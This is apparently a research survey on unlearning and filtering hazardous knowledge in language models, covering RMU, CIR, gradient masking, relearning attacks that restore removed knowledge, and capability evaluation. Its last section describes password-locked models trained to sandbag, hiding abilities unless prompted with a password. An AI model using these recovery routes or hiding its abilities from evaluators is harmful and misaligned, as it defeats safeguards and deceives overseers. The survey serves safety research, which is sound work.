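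Later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. RMU does not use the model's confidence in a particular answer. Similarity between the activations for texts to forget and texts to keep matters more, because it makes steps 2 and 3 conflict. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this conflict for hazardous knowledge. RMU left Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score high when the retain set came from the same field as the forget set.

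### Rare facts give way sooner

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) test the effect of frequency most directly in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, and showed one group of biographies ten times as often as the others. The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people, and could then answer questions about the rest. They then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn one attribute, such as each person's employer, for either the frequent group or an infrequent one.

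Unlearning worked equally well on frequent and infrequent biographies when tested with questions, with accuracy dropping below 20% on both. But when the researchers gave the smallest model the beginning of a biography to continue, its accuracy was about 20 points higher on the frequent biographies than on the infrequent ones. Results for other attributes and model sizes were similar.

The question scores hid the difference because the unlearning had also used questions. That kind of training can break the path from a question to its answer while leaving the link between a person and an employer elsewhere in the weights. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models. In an extreme case, training a model to reply "I don't know" left completion accuracy above 98% for both groups.

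Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. The facts covered capital cities, book authors and assorted Wikipedia questions, and the researchers counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in the training text. The typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical infrequent one. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the infrequent facts more thoroughly. It sometimes stopped answering reworded questions about frequent facts, but its score for judging whether those facts were true stayed above 99% of the original.

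These results support the first prediction, but not necessarily the reason behind it. Before unlearning, the small models completed nearly all the biographies correctly, so any noise in how they stored the infrequent facts didn't noticeably lower accuracy. Even an infrequent biography came up about 100 times over the 100 passes through the data. Repetition may have given the frequent facts a larger margin of safety, or more copies in different parts of the network, even if interference played no role. All of the facts were also harmless, and a dangerous detail that appears in three documents would be much rarer than most of them.

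An older result seems to point the other way. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods for unlearning in image classifiers did worst on the most memorised examples. An example counts as memorised if the classifier gets it right only when it was in the training data. Such examples are typically oddities and mislabelled pictures. But the paper measured success by how closely the unlearned classifier matched one retrained without the examples. A classifier retrained without an ordinary picture of a cat still recognises it, because it was trained on many other cats, so there is almost nothing to unlearn.

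Someone removing hazardous knowledge has a different goal, which is to remove the ability even if the remaining training data would have taught it anyway. By that standard, a procedure that a model can work out from ordinary biology should be harder to remove than an arbitrary detail.

### Forgetting what the model never knew

A developer may not know whether a model has learned a very rare fact. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a forget set includes facts the model never learned. They took a model that had learned facts about fictitious authors and ran gradient ascent on five of those facts for each of 20 authors. In a second run, they added five facts per author that the model had never seen.

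| Average probability of the right answer | Before | Known facts only | Known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts to forget | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Adding the unknown facts barely improved the forgetting but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. This happened because the gradients for unknown facts overlapped broadly with those for retained facts, whereas the gradients for known facts had little in common with them. Gradient ascent makes the largest updates when *p* is near zero, so trying to unlearn a long list of obscure hazardous details could do most of its damage through the details that the model never stored.

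Testing the model first and dropping what it doesn't know would avoid some of this. *Weighted gradient ascent*, one of the methods that Wybitul and colleagues used, also helps. It multiplies the loss on each token by *p*^α, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token. They set α to 0.1, which gives a token with a probability of 0.001 about half the weight of one with a probability near 1.

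The exact figures may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, facts added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster under unlearning than facts from the original training. The facts about invented authors were added by fine-tuning, while the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used were part of their models' original training.

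### What overlap costs

Unlearning usually does the most collateral damage to knowledge close to the target. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves this for gradient ascent in a simple linear model. For language models, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples were damaged more the closer they were to the forget set in the model's representation space.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the weight update that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and compared it with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. By their measure, the first update would weaken the Spanish fact 84% as much as the French one. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", and some of them damage the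 model's general representation of capitals or its processing of the sentence. The update would weaken more distant facts, such as what diamond contains, only about 8% as much as the French one.

Unlearning might damage nearby facts simply because they are about similar things. Testing whether a model's internal organisation also matters requires keeping the facts the same and changing the model. Wybitul and colleagues did this with six models of 254 million parameters, all trained on the same English Wikipedia text. Five of them used selective gradient masking, which steers biology into a small set of reserved weights, in between 20% and 100% of their training steps. By three measures, more masking moved the final layer's activations for biology articles further from those for other subjects.

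The researchers then unlearned biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning that the models gave the right next word about a third less probability on average. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the model trained without masking lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most disentangled models did. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

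Medicine, chemistry and other subjects close to biology are a harder test because none of the methods tried to protect them. Weighted gradient ascent damaged the unmasked model's performance in these subjects about four times as much as the masked model's, but RMU produced no clear ordering.

This is the best evidence that entanglement inside a model makes unlearning harder. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in one of the 32 attention heads (components that move information between words) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Unlearning might therefore be easier partly because of where the knowledge is, rather than how much it overlaps with other knowledge.

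The six models had different losses before unlearning, so the researchers measured each one's changes from its own starting point. But masking may also have made some models worse at biology. If so, the first prediction alone would explain why biology was easier to remove from them. Comparing models that perform equally well on biology would help separate the two explanations. Biology is also a broad, common subject, so the experiment tests entanglement in general rather than rare or hazardous facts.

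Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied overlap between individual entities, including medical terms and groups of people. They compared a model's activations on two entities' names, after correcting for the directions in which all names vary most. They counted the two as superposed if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) reached 0.9 in at least one layer. Then they made the model unlearn some entities and checked what happened to others they hadn't targeted.

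Factual correctness, scored from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.33 for superposed entities and 0.08 for unrelated ones. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities instead lowered the superposed entities' score by only 0.05. The damage could be as severe as the intended forgetting. Under gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for medical terms the model should have retained fell from 0.83 to 0.51, while the score for the entities chosen for removal fell from 0.81 to 0.52.

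The two sets of removals were the same size but were not matched for how thoroughly the model forgot them, which could explain some of the difference. A similarity of 0.9 is also very high, so some of these pairs may be alike in meaning and not just in direction. Li and colleagues included only entities the model could already describe, which leaves out the faintly stored knowledge that step 3 is about.

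### Taking the shared part out of the update

If shared directions cause the damage, a developer can try to remove them from the update before applying it. Sondej and Yang call their version of this *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR). It relies on the fact that each token's update to a weight matrix is proportional to *ua*ᵀ, where *a* is the incoming activation and *u* is the gradient at the matrix's output. On another text with activation *b*, the update changes the matrix's output in proportion to *a* · *b*.

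Two facts might have activations *a* = (3, 1, 0) and *b* = (3, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents what they share, such as being about capitals, and the others are specific to each fact. An update built from *a* affects the first fact with strength *a* · *a* = 10 and the second with strength *a* · *b* = 9. Removing the shared coordinate from the update leaves (0, 1, 0), which affects the first fact with strength 1 and the second with strength 0. The step must then be ten times larger to have the same effect on the first fact, but it no longer affects the second.

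In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions are shared, so CIR estimates them:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record *a* and *u* at each feed-forward module.
2. Calculate their averages and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. Subtract the part of every *a* and *u* that lies along those directions (24 components for activations and 36 for gradients).
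4. Build the update from what remains and apply it. After each pass through the forget set, calculate the components again.

The method assumes that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. If the specific content of dangerous facts is in rarely used directions, as the argument about noisy storage suggests, the method is a good way to reach it.

Sondej and Yang tested how well CIR removes hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, using 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They measured accuracy after trying to restore the lost knowledge by training the model on related facts. CIR reduced this accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for the other methods.

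The ratios make the improvement look larger than it is. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best competitor in biology must have achieved a reduction of little more than one point. The tuning experiments on cybersecurity give a more informative comparison. With a method called Circuit Breakers, which also disrupts activations on the forget set, accuracy after the attempted recovery was 57.2%. Adding the collapse step, which leaves shared directions out of the update, lowered it to 43.7%. Also replacing the loss function with the researchers' own lowered it to 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

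Sondej and colleagues later found that the 50 directions in which hazardous text varied most are shared with harmless text. Standard methods made 33 to 41% of their change in these 50 directions, measured within the directions analysed, compared with about 6% for the team's newer method, RepSelect. They also found that each of the less prominent directions carries only a weak signal about what to forget, but that together they carry most of the signal specific to the forget set.

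However, a 0.1% rise in loss on Wikipedia doesn't prove that unlearning a hazardous fact left its neighbours intact. Losing rarely mentioned harmless details would hardly change the average loss, and if rare features overlap mainly with other rare features, as they may in toy networks, unlearning would damage those details most. *PreUnlearn* (2026) raises a similar concern about standard benchmarks and proposes estimating, before unlearning starts, which knowledge is at risk.

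### Does overlap protect a fact?

The two predictions are mostly about different quantities. Krishnan and colleagues compared how thoroughly a model forgets, while Wybitul and colleagues held the amount of forgetting fixed and compared the damage. Removing a fact can therefore be easy and still do a lot of damage. The predictions would conflict only if overlap also made the fact itself harder to destroy, and the evidence on that varies by method.

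Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models on *Harry Potter* and on US senators. They scored each question by how many well-connected names it contained, based on which names appear together in the source texts. Before unlearning, models recalled more of the high-scoring facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation weakened but stayed positive after an unlearning method that trains the model to give generic continuations. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, the correlation was between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were now less likely to survive.

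Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. But questions with more names also look more like the forget set, so a simpler possibility is that the model learned to fail on questions of that kind. Their score measures connections between names in texts, not overlap inside the model, and well-connected characters are presumably also mentioned more often.

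Strength and overlap may also interact. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, toy networks learned a series of tasks, and the features that faded most were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features faded little despite overlap. The forgetting was accidental rather than deliberate unlearning, and all the features were equally rare. But if a language model stores hazardous details weakly and with high interference, as claimed in step 3, the same pattern would make them easy to destroy. The difficulty would be sparing everything around them.

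Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, come closest to varying frequency and overlap together. They trained an English-German translation model with 220 million parameters, and added sets of 512 examples that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times during training. Some sets contained ordinary sentence pairs, which overlap heavily with the rest of the data, and others contained random ten-character strings, which have almost no overlap with it.

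Removing the sentences harmed translation more than removing the strings did, even when both had been repeated the same number of times. The strings also took more steps to forget. Overlap explains both results in this experiment, because unlearning some sentences also weakened the model's memory of similar ones it had trained on.

Random strings differ from sentences in more than overlap, though, because they contain no pattern that could be useful elsewhere. No published experiment appears to vary both the frequency of meaningful facts and their measured entanglement in a language model. One could combine the two main designs by adding invented biographies at several frequencies to the training text of the six models with graded entanglement. After unlearning some of the biographies, one would need to measure the damage to the rest separately at each frequency, because an overall average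 would mostly reflect the common ones.

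## Does removed knowledge stay removed?

After unlearning, a model may fail every question about a subject and still hold the knowledge in its weights. One test is to train the model briefly and measure how much of the knowledge returns. If this training restores far more than the new text could have taught, most of the knowledge was already there. The speed of relearning also matters in practice, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further.

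### Measuring what comes back

In the most informative version of this test, the model relearns some of the forgotten facts and then answers questions about others. Xiao and colleagues followed a 2024 design by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a collection of facts, trained it again on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%, splitting the facts so that the two parts had as little information in common as possible. With RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on a forbidden subject, accuracy changed as follows:

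| Facts | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |

The dates are harmless facts, but they give the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge. Knowing the date of one event is almost no help in working out the date of another, so the extra training is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The two WMDP rows are harder to interpret, because training on some biology questions could teach a model related biology, or just how to handle the test. O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology and scores on hazardous-knowledge questions often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting cues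 in the questions.

A never-trained control model deals with this problem. It has the same design as the unlearned model, but its training text never included the target material. Researchers give both models the same further training. Whatever the control gains must come from the new text or from better test-taking, and any faster progress by the unlearned model points to something left in its weights. If the unlearned model needs *N*ᵤ steps to return to normal and the control needs *N*꜀, the saving is

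1 − *N*ᵤ/*N*꜀

*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that a small model trained on Wikipedia, after unlearning biology with RMU, needed only 50 training steps to return to its original loss on biology articles. A model trained without those articles needed 325 steps to reach the same loss, so RMU had mostly hidden the biology rather than removed it.

### Traces that answers don't reveal

Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible answers. A model never trained on the fact gives the right one a probability of 0.1%, and a model with a faint trace of it gives 1%. Both will almost always answer wrongly. In log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%, the first model starts at −6.9 and the second at −4.6. If each training step raises the log-odds by about the same amount, the second model reaches 50% in a third fewer steps. An evaluator who looked at probabilities instead of answers could have detected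 this trace without training the model further.

A trace of the knowledge could also remain without changing the model's output probabilities. For example, the original weights might add 7 to the log-odds of the right answer, and unlearning might build a second mechanism that subtracts 7. The outputs would then match those of a model that never learned the fact, but anything that weakened the second mechanism would make the right answer more likely again. If the same mechanism suppressed a thousand facts, relearning a few of them could bring back the rest.

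Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the control, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs on both languages until the two nearly matched. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the control. They found the same for multiplication and division. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, so this is evidence about hidden knowledge in general, not about rare facts.

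The best evidence on rare material comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made a classifier unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes that looked unlike most other aeroplanes. A classifier retrained from scratch without those pictures recognised just under half of them, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to around that level. The researchers then trained the classifiers further on only the pictures they were supposed to remember. The unlearned classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, even though none of those pictures appeared in the further training. The retrained classifier's accuracy on them stayed the same.

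The test showed nothing for typical aeroplanes, because the retrained classifier recognised those anyway. It can therefore reveal a dormant trace of an arbitrary hazardous detail more easily than a trace of a procedure that follows from textbook biology.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the further an unlearning method had moved the weights, the better it tended to resist relearning. The methods that were easiest to reverse had barely changed the weights. Adding random noise to every weight, or rewarding distance from the original model, made the forgetting last longer. Both techniques also made the classifiers less accurate on new pictures, and in general the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy. Removal may be especially easy to reverse for faintly stored facts, because a developer who stops as soon as the model gives wrong answers may have moved the weights very little.

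Small weight changes may also explain why quantization has restored unlearned knowledge in some language models. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that large language models are vulnerable because unlearning spreads its effect over so many weights that each one hardly moves. Quantizing their own, much smaller classifiers did not restore any unlearned knowledge.

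### Unlearning since 2024

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo early unlearning, and introduced TAR, a method meant to withstand thousands of steps. But TAR gave no extra protection to Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, and O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparisons partly because earlier tests had shown that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities.

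The weakness persists in newer work. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports nearly complete recovery after about 24 steps in one experiment. Recovery depended most on whether the new text resembled the forgotten text in sentence structure, and much less on whether it resembled the test questions.

Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the few directions in which a model's activations vary most. Many texts share these directions, and standard methods make most of their changes along them. In a simplified mathematical model of relearning, the share of the change along direction *k* that further training reverses is about

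1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. By the time training has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, recovery along the main directions was often above 90%.

If the specialised content of hazardous text lies in the minor directions, a method that changes only the shared directions may block access to a rare fact but leave its specialised content unchanged.

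Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the main directions from the unlearning objective. This alone made little difference to RMU on WMDP. They got much better results when they applied it to a different unlearning loss and combined it with CIR, which removes shared directions from the weight update. After relearning, accuracy was 31.6% on cybersecurity and 26.4% on biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by less than a point. When they removed random directions instead, as a check, accuracy on cybersecurity recovered to 37.6%. These are strong results against relearning, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether cleverly worded prompts or quantization could bring the knowledge back.

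A more drastic option is to damage the whole network and then repair it. Lee and colleagues take a model that has unlearned something, shrink its weights, mix in random noise and train the result to copy the outputs of the undamaged version. This trains the model to behave as it did after unlearning, without training it to rebuild the knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. At the strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much computation. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also mixes random values into the weights, in small amounts and repeatedly.

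### Keeping knowledge out from the start

If deletion is this difficult, a developer might prefer that the model never learn the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed training documents flagged by a list of biology terms. In one version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase of training. The control was an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text.

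They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce ability outside biology. To limit the damage to knowledge of harmless science, in the version with the classifier they replaced the documents removed from the final training phase with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved.

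They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is a better test of what was in the weights because the text contains almost nothing that would answer the hazardous questions. Models protected by Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations on dangerous subjects, quickly regained the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models regained none, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

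Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A small classifier marked medical words and phrases, and the model either got no training signal from them or saw a placeholder in their place. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge, and biology for the nearby knowledge that a developer would want to keep. They trained filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. The token filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other subjects.

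Fine-tuning that model until its medical loss returned to normal took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after RMU, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found.

Selective gradient masking keeps the dangerous text but controls where the model stores it. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes three rules:

1. When a training text carries the label "biology", it can change only a small set of reserved weights.
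2. When a text carries the label "not biology", the network runs with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to do without them.
3. Texts without a confident label train the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover its biology, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than that model, but less than a model trained without the biology articles alone. Masking used about 5% more computing power. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an earlier version of the idea, in which researchers labelled only 20 virology-related tokens while training a 700-million-parameter model. After they removed the reserved part and retrained the model on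 some virology text, its loss was still 0.18 higher on the WMDP biology papers, compared with 0.03 higher on general educational text.

### Slower than a model that never knew

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further and train against the unwanted subject while the model is still learning everything else. They filtered out the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table compares the results at about 1 billion parameters. Recovery means reaching an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. The last column gives the increase in loss on biology questions before any fine-tuning.

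| Method | Medical tokens needed for recovery | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

The suppressed model took 20 times as much text to recover as the filtered one, which had never trained on the removed documents. Relearning speed therefore depends on more than leftover knowledge. A model that relearns faster than a never-trained control probably has a trace of the knowledge, but if it relearns more slowly, something is impeding relearning and the model could still have a trace.

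Some obstacles to relearning are also much weaker than the initial rise in loss suggests. In one variant, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the training algorithm uses to compute its updates, and the loss on medical text rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5. Nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

The amounts in the table are too small to learn medicine from, since a hundred thousand tokens is about one book. The filtered model had presumably learned a good deal of medicine from the remaining text, and part of its recovery may reflect adapting to the style of medical papers. This could explain why filtering seems much less durable here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested answers to questions instead of average loss. Questions are the better measure for hazardous details, because a model could predict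 the prose of a virology paper quite well while getting a critical number wrong.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of proteins, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.12 and hardly changed performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster at viral tasks as they got bigger.

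Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance in every size of model for less than $80 in computing costs. The researchers estimated that a full run of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning would cost about $50. Filtering can be far more durable than unlearning and still be cheap to reverse for someone who has the right data and knows how to train a model.

The protein experiments also show why relearning tests need a control. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model to predict mutation effects in non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. In an unlearned model, this improvement would look like hidden knowledge coming back. The filtered model never had that knowledge, so the improvement must have come from skills that apply to proteins in general.

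Learning about one family of viruses did little to help the model with another. When the filter removed only some families, performance on the rest changed little. Controlling access to a few sensitive datasets might therefore work better for this kind of model than for a language model, which can learn the same biology from many sources.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

No filter catches every relevant document. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of them. If the misses are random, filtering makes each hazardous fact 50 times rarer in the training data. The effect on the model then depends on how the network stores that fact.

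If storage is all or nothing, as in the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, whether a fact survives filtering depends on how far its frequency was above the storage threshold. A fact at ten times the threshold would fall to a fifth of it, and the model would not store it. A fact at 200 times the threshold would still be at four times the threshold after filtering, so it would survive. Larger models have lower thresholds, and by the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, a model 30 times larger would have a threshold low enough to offset the filter completely.

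For a quantity that can be roughly right, the water-filling model predicts a blurred copy instead. In the same example of a fact 200 times above the cut-off, the filter would raise the distortion from 0.005 to 0.25. An imperfect filter could create the noisy storage that was originally attributed to rarity alone. Such a trace might be too weak to show up in a test but still help an attacker recover the knowledge.

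Experiments on broad subjects look more like the second case. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. When filters missed a small share of the Spanish text in a bilingual collection of children's stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. But any Spanish sentence can improve a model's Spanish in general, whereas the model learns an arbitrary fact only from texts that mention it. One could test which case applies to single facts by adding invented biographies to the training text at a frequency just below the threshold, then comparing how fast the model learns those biographies and new ones in fine-tuning.

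Real filters also miss documents systematically. If the only three documents that contain a detail are in a language the filter doesn't cover, filtering doesn't make the detail any rarer.

Selective gradient masking is designed to work even when some documents on a subject are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, unlabelled texts on it mostly change those weights too. In the bilingual experiment, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled, but with the reserved weights removed, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. It is unclear whether the method would work for a detail that appears in only three documents, because the network would have little data from which to learn how the detail relates to the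 rest of the subject.

Filtering became more effective with scale in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that very capable models might be able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Information in the prompt

Removing knowledge from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the text.

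This limits filtering most for rare details, because a missing temperature or catalogue number fits in one line of a prompt. Leaving such a detail out of the weights only hinders people who can't find it elsewhere. Years of laboratory judgment are much harder to put in a prompt, but a model may learn much of that judgment from ordinary science, which developers don't want to filter out.

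## What can capability tests miss?

After filtering or unlearning, a developer still has to test what the model can do, usually by asking it questions or setting it tasks. A low score could mean that the knowledge is absent, stored noisily, hard to recall or suppressed. Evaluators can tell these apart only by changing the test and seeing how the score changes.

### What each condition predicts

The table gives predictions for a rare, arbitrary fact, such as one number in a procedure. The fine-tuning examples cover the same subject but leave out the fact itself. The predictions follow from the definitions of the four conditions. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions, mostly on harmless facts.

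| Condition | Repeated sampling | Longer reasoning | A hint | Fine-tuning on a few examples | Fine-tuning on many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Right only as often as a guess | No gain, unless the model can deduce the fact | Gains only what the hint gives away | Better format, same errors | Better grasp of the subject, but the fact stays missing |
| Low fidelity | Right somewhat more often than a guess | Small gain | Large gain, because the hint adds to the trace | Little gain | Occasional gain on half-known facts |
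| Hard to recall | Varies, and the right answer may never appear | Often a large gain | Large gain, especially from the original context | Some gain, if the examples teach a better way to answer | Uncertain |
| Suppressed | Refusals or weak answers nearly every time | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain across the whole subject | Little beyond the first few examples |

Hints reduce the number of samples needed to tell a faint trace of a fact from no trace. In the earlier example of a question with 1,000 plausible answers, a faint trace raised the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 1%, a difference that takes hundreds of samples to notice. If a hint rules out all but ten answers, the chance is 10% without the trace and 53% with it, and ten samples will usually be enough. A model without the fact might still favour one option by accident, so the evaluator should average over many facts.

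### The right answer that never appears

Sampling can also miss facts about which a model holds a good deal of information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 harmless facts concerning spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate in several ways and calculated

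*K* = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher

The *external* scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of producing the answer, and another is the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from applying a linear probe to the model's activations. The researchers trained the probe on other questions.

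One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to answer "BMW" than anything else. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, its "True" replies did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

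The internal *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external one in relative terms (for example, 70% of pairs ranked correctly rather than 50%). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 56% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples.

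The model may not have stored those facts accurately, though. As with multiple-choice questions, an imprecise record may be enough to pick out the right answer, and a probe could do this partly by ruling out the others. Either way, the weights hold information that sampling misses.

An evaluator who samples a fixed number of times can rule out only answers that the model gives fairly often. If the right answer has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is

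1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 1%, ten samples will include the answer about 10% of the time, and it takes about 300 to include it 95% of the time. Ten failures in a row are good evidence only against a *p* above roughly 26%. A thousand failures lower that limit to 0.3%, but some of the answers that the probe ranked first had an even lower *p*.

A model can also succeed in a large sample by guessing. With 1,000 equally plausible answers, 1,000 blind guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Evaluators need to compare how often the right answer appears with how often guessing would produce it. They can also ask the model to rank or check candidate answers, which may reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the answers it generates.

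### Locked skills and badly stored ones

The clearest evidence about fine-tuning as a capability test comes from models deliberately trained to hide what they can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much ability returned.

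On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one field usually restored ability in others, even when each field had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model restored only part of the ability. Without any demonstrations, the model could be rewarded for right answers, but this depended on the locked model sometimes producing one, which it rarely did when it imitated a model that was very bad at maths.

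These locks were fairly weak. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that prompting and further training easily unlock earlier locked models, so these models are an easy test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses stronger locks, which change the model's internal representations as well as its answers.

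But even a perfect lock would be a poor stand-in for noisy storage. A locked model has an intact skill and a learned rule about when to use it, so a few examples that change the rule can restore everything it was suppressing. Badly stored facts share no such rule. Each is missing different information, so a demonstration of one usually doesn't help recover another. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that they also trained their models specifically to do the locked tasks well, which may make those skills easier to reach than naturally hidden ones.

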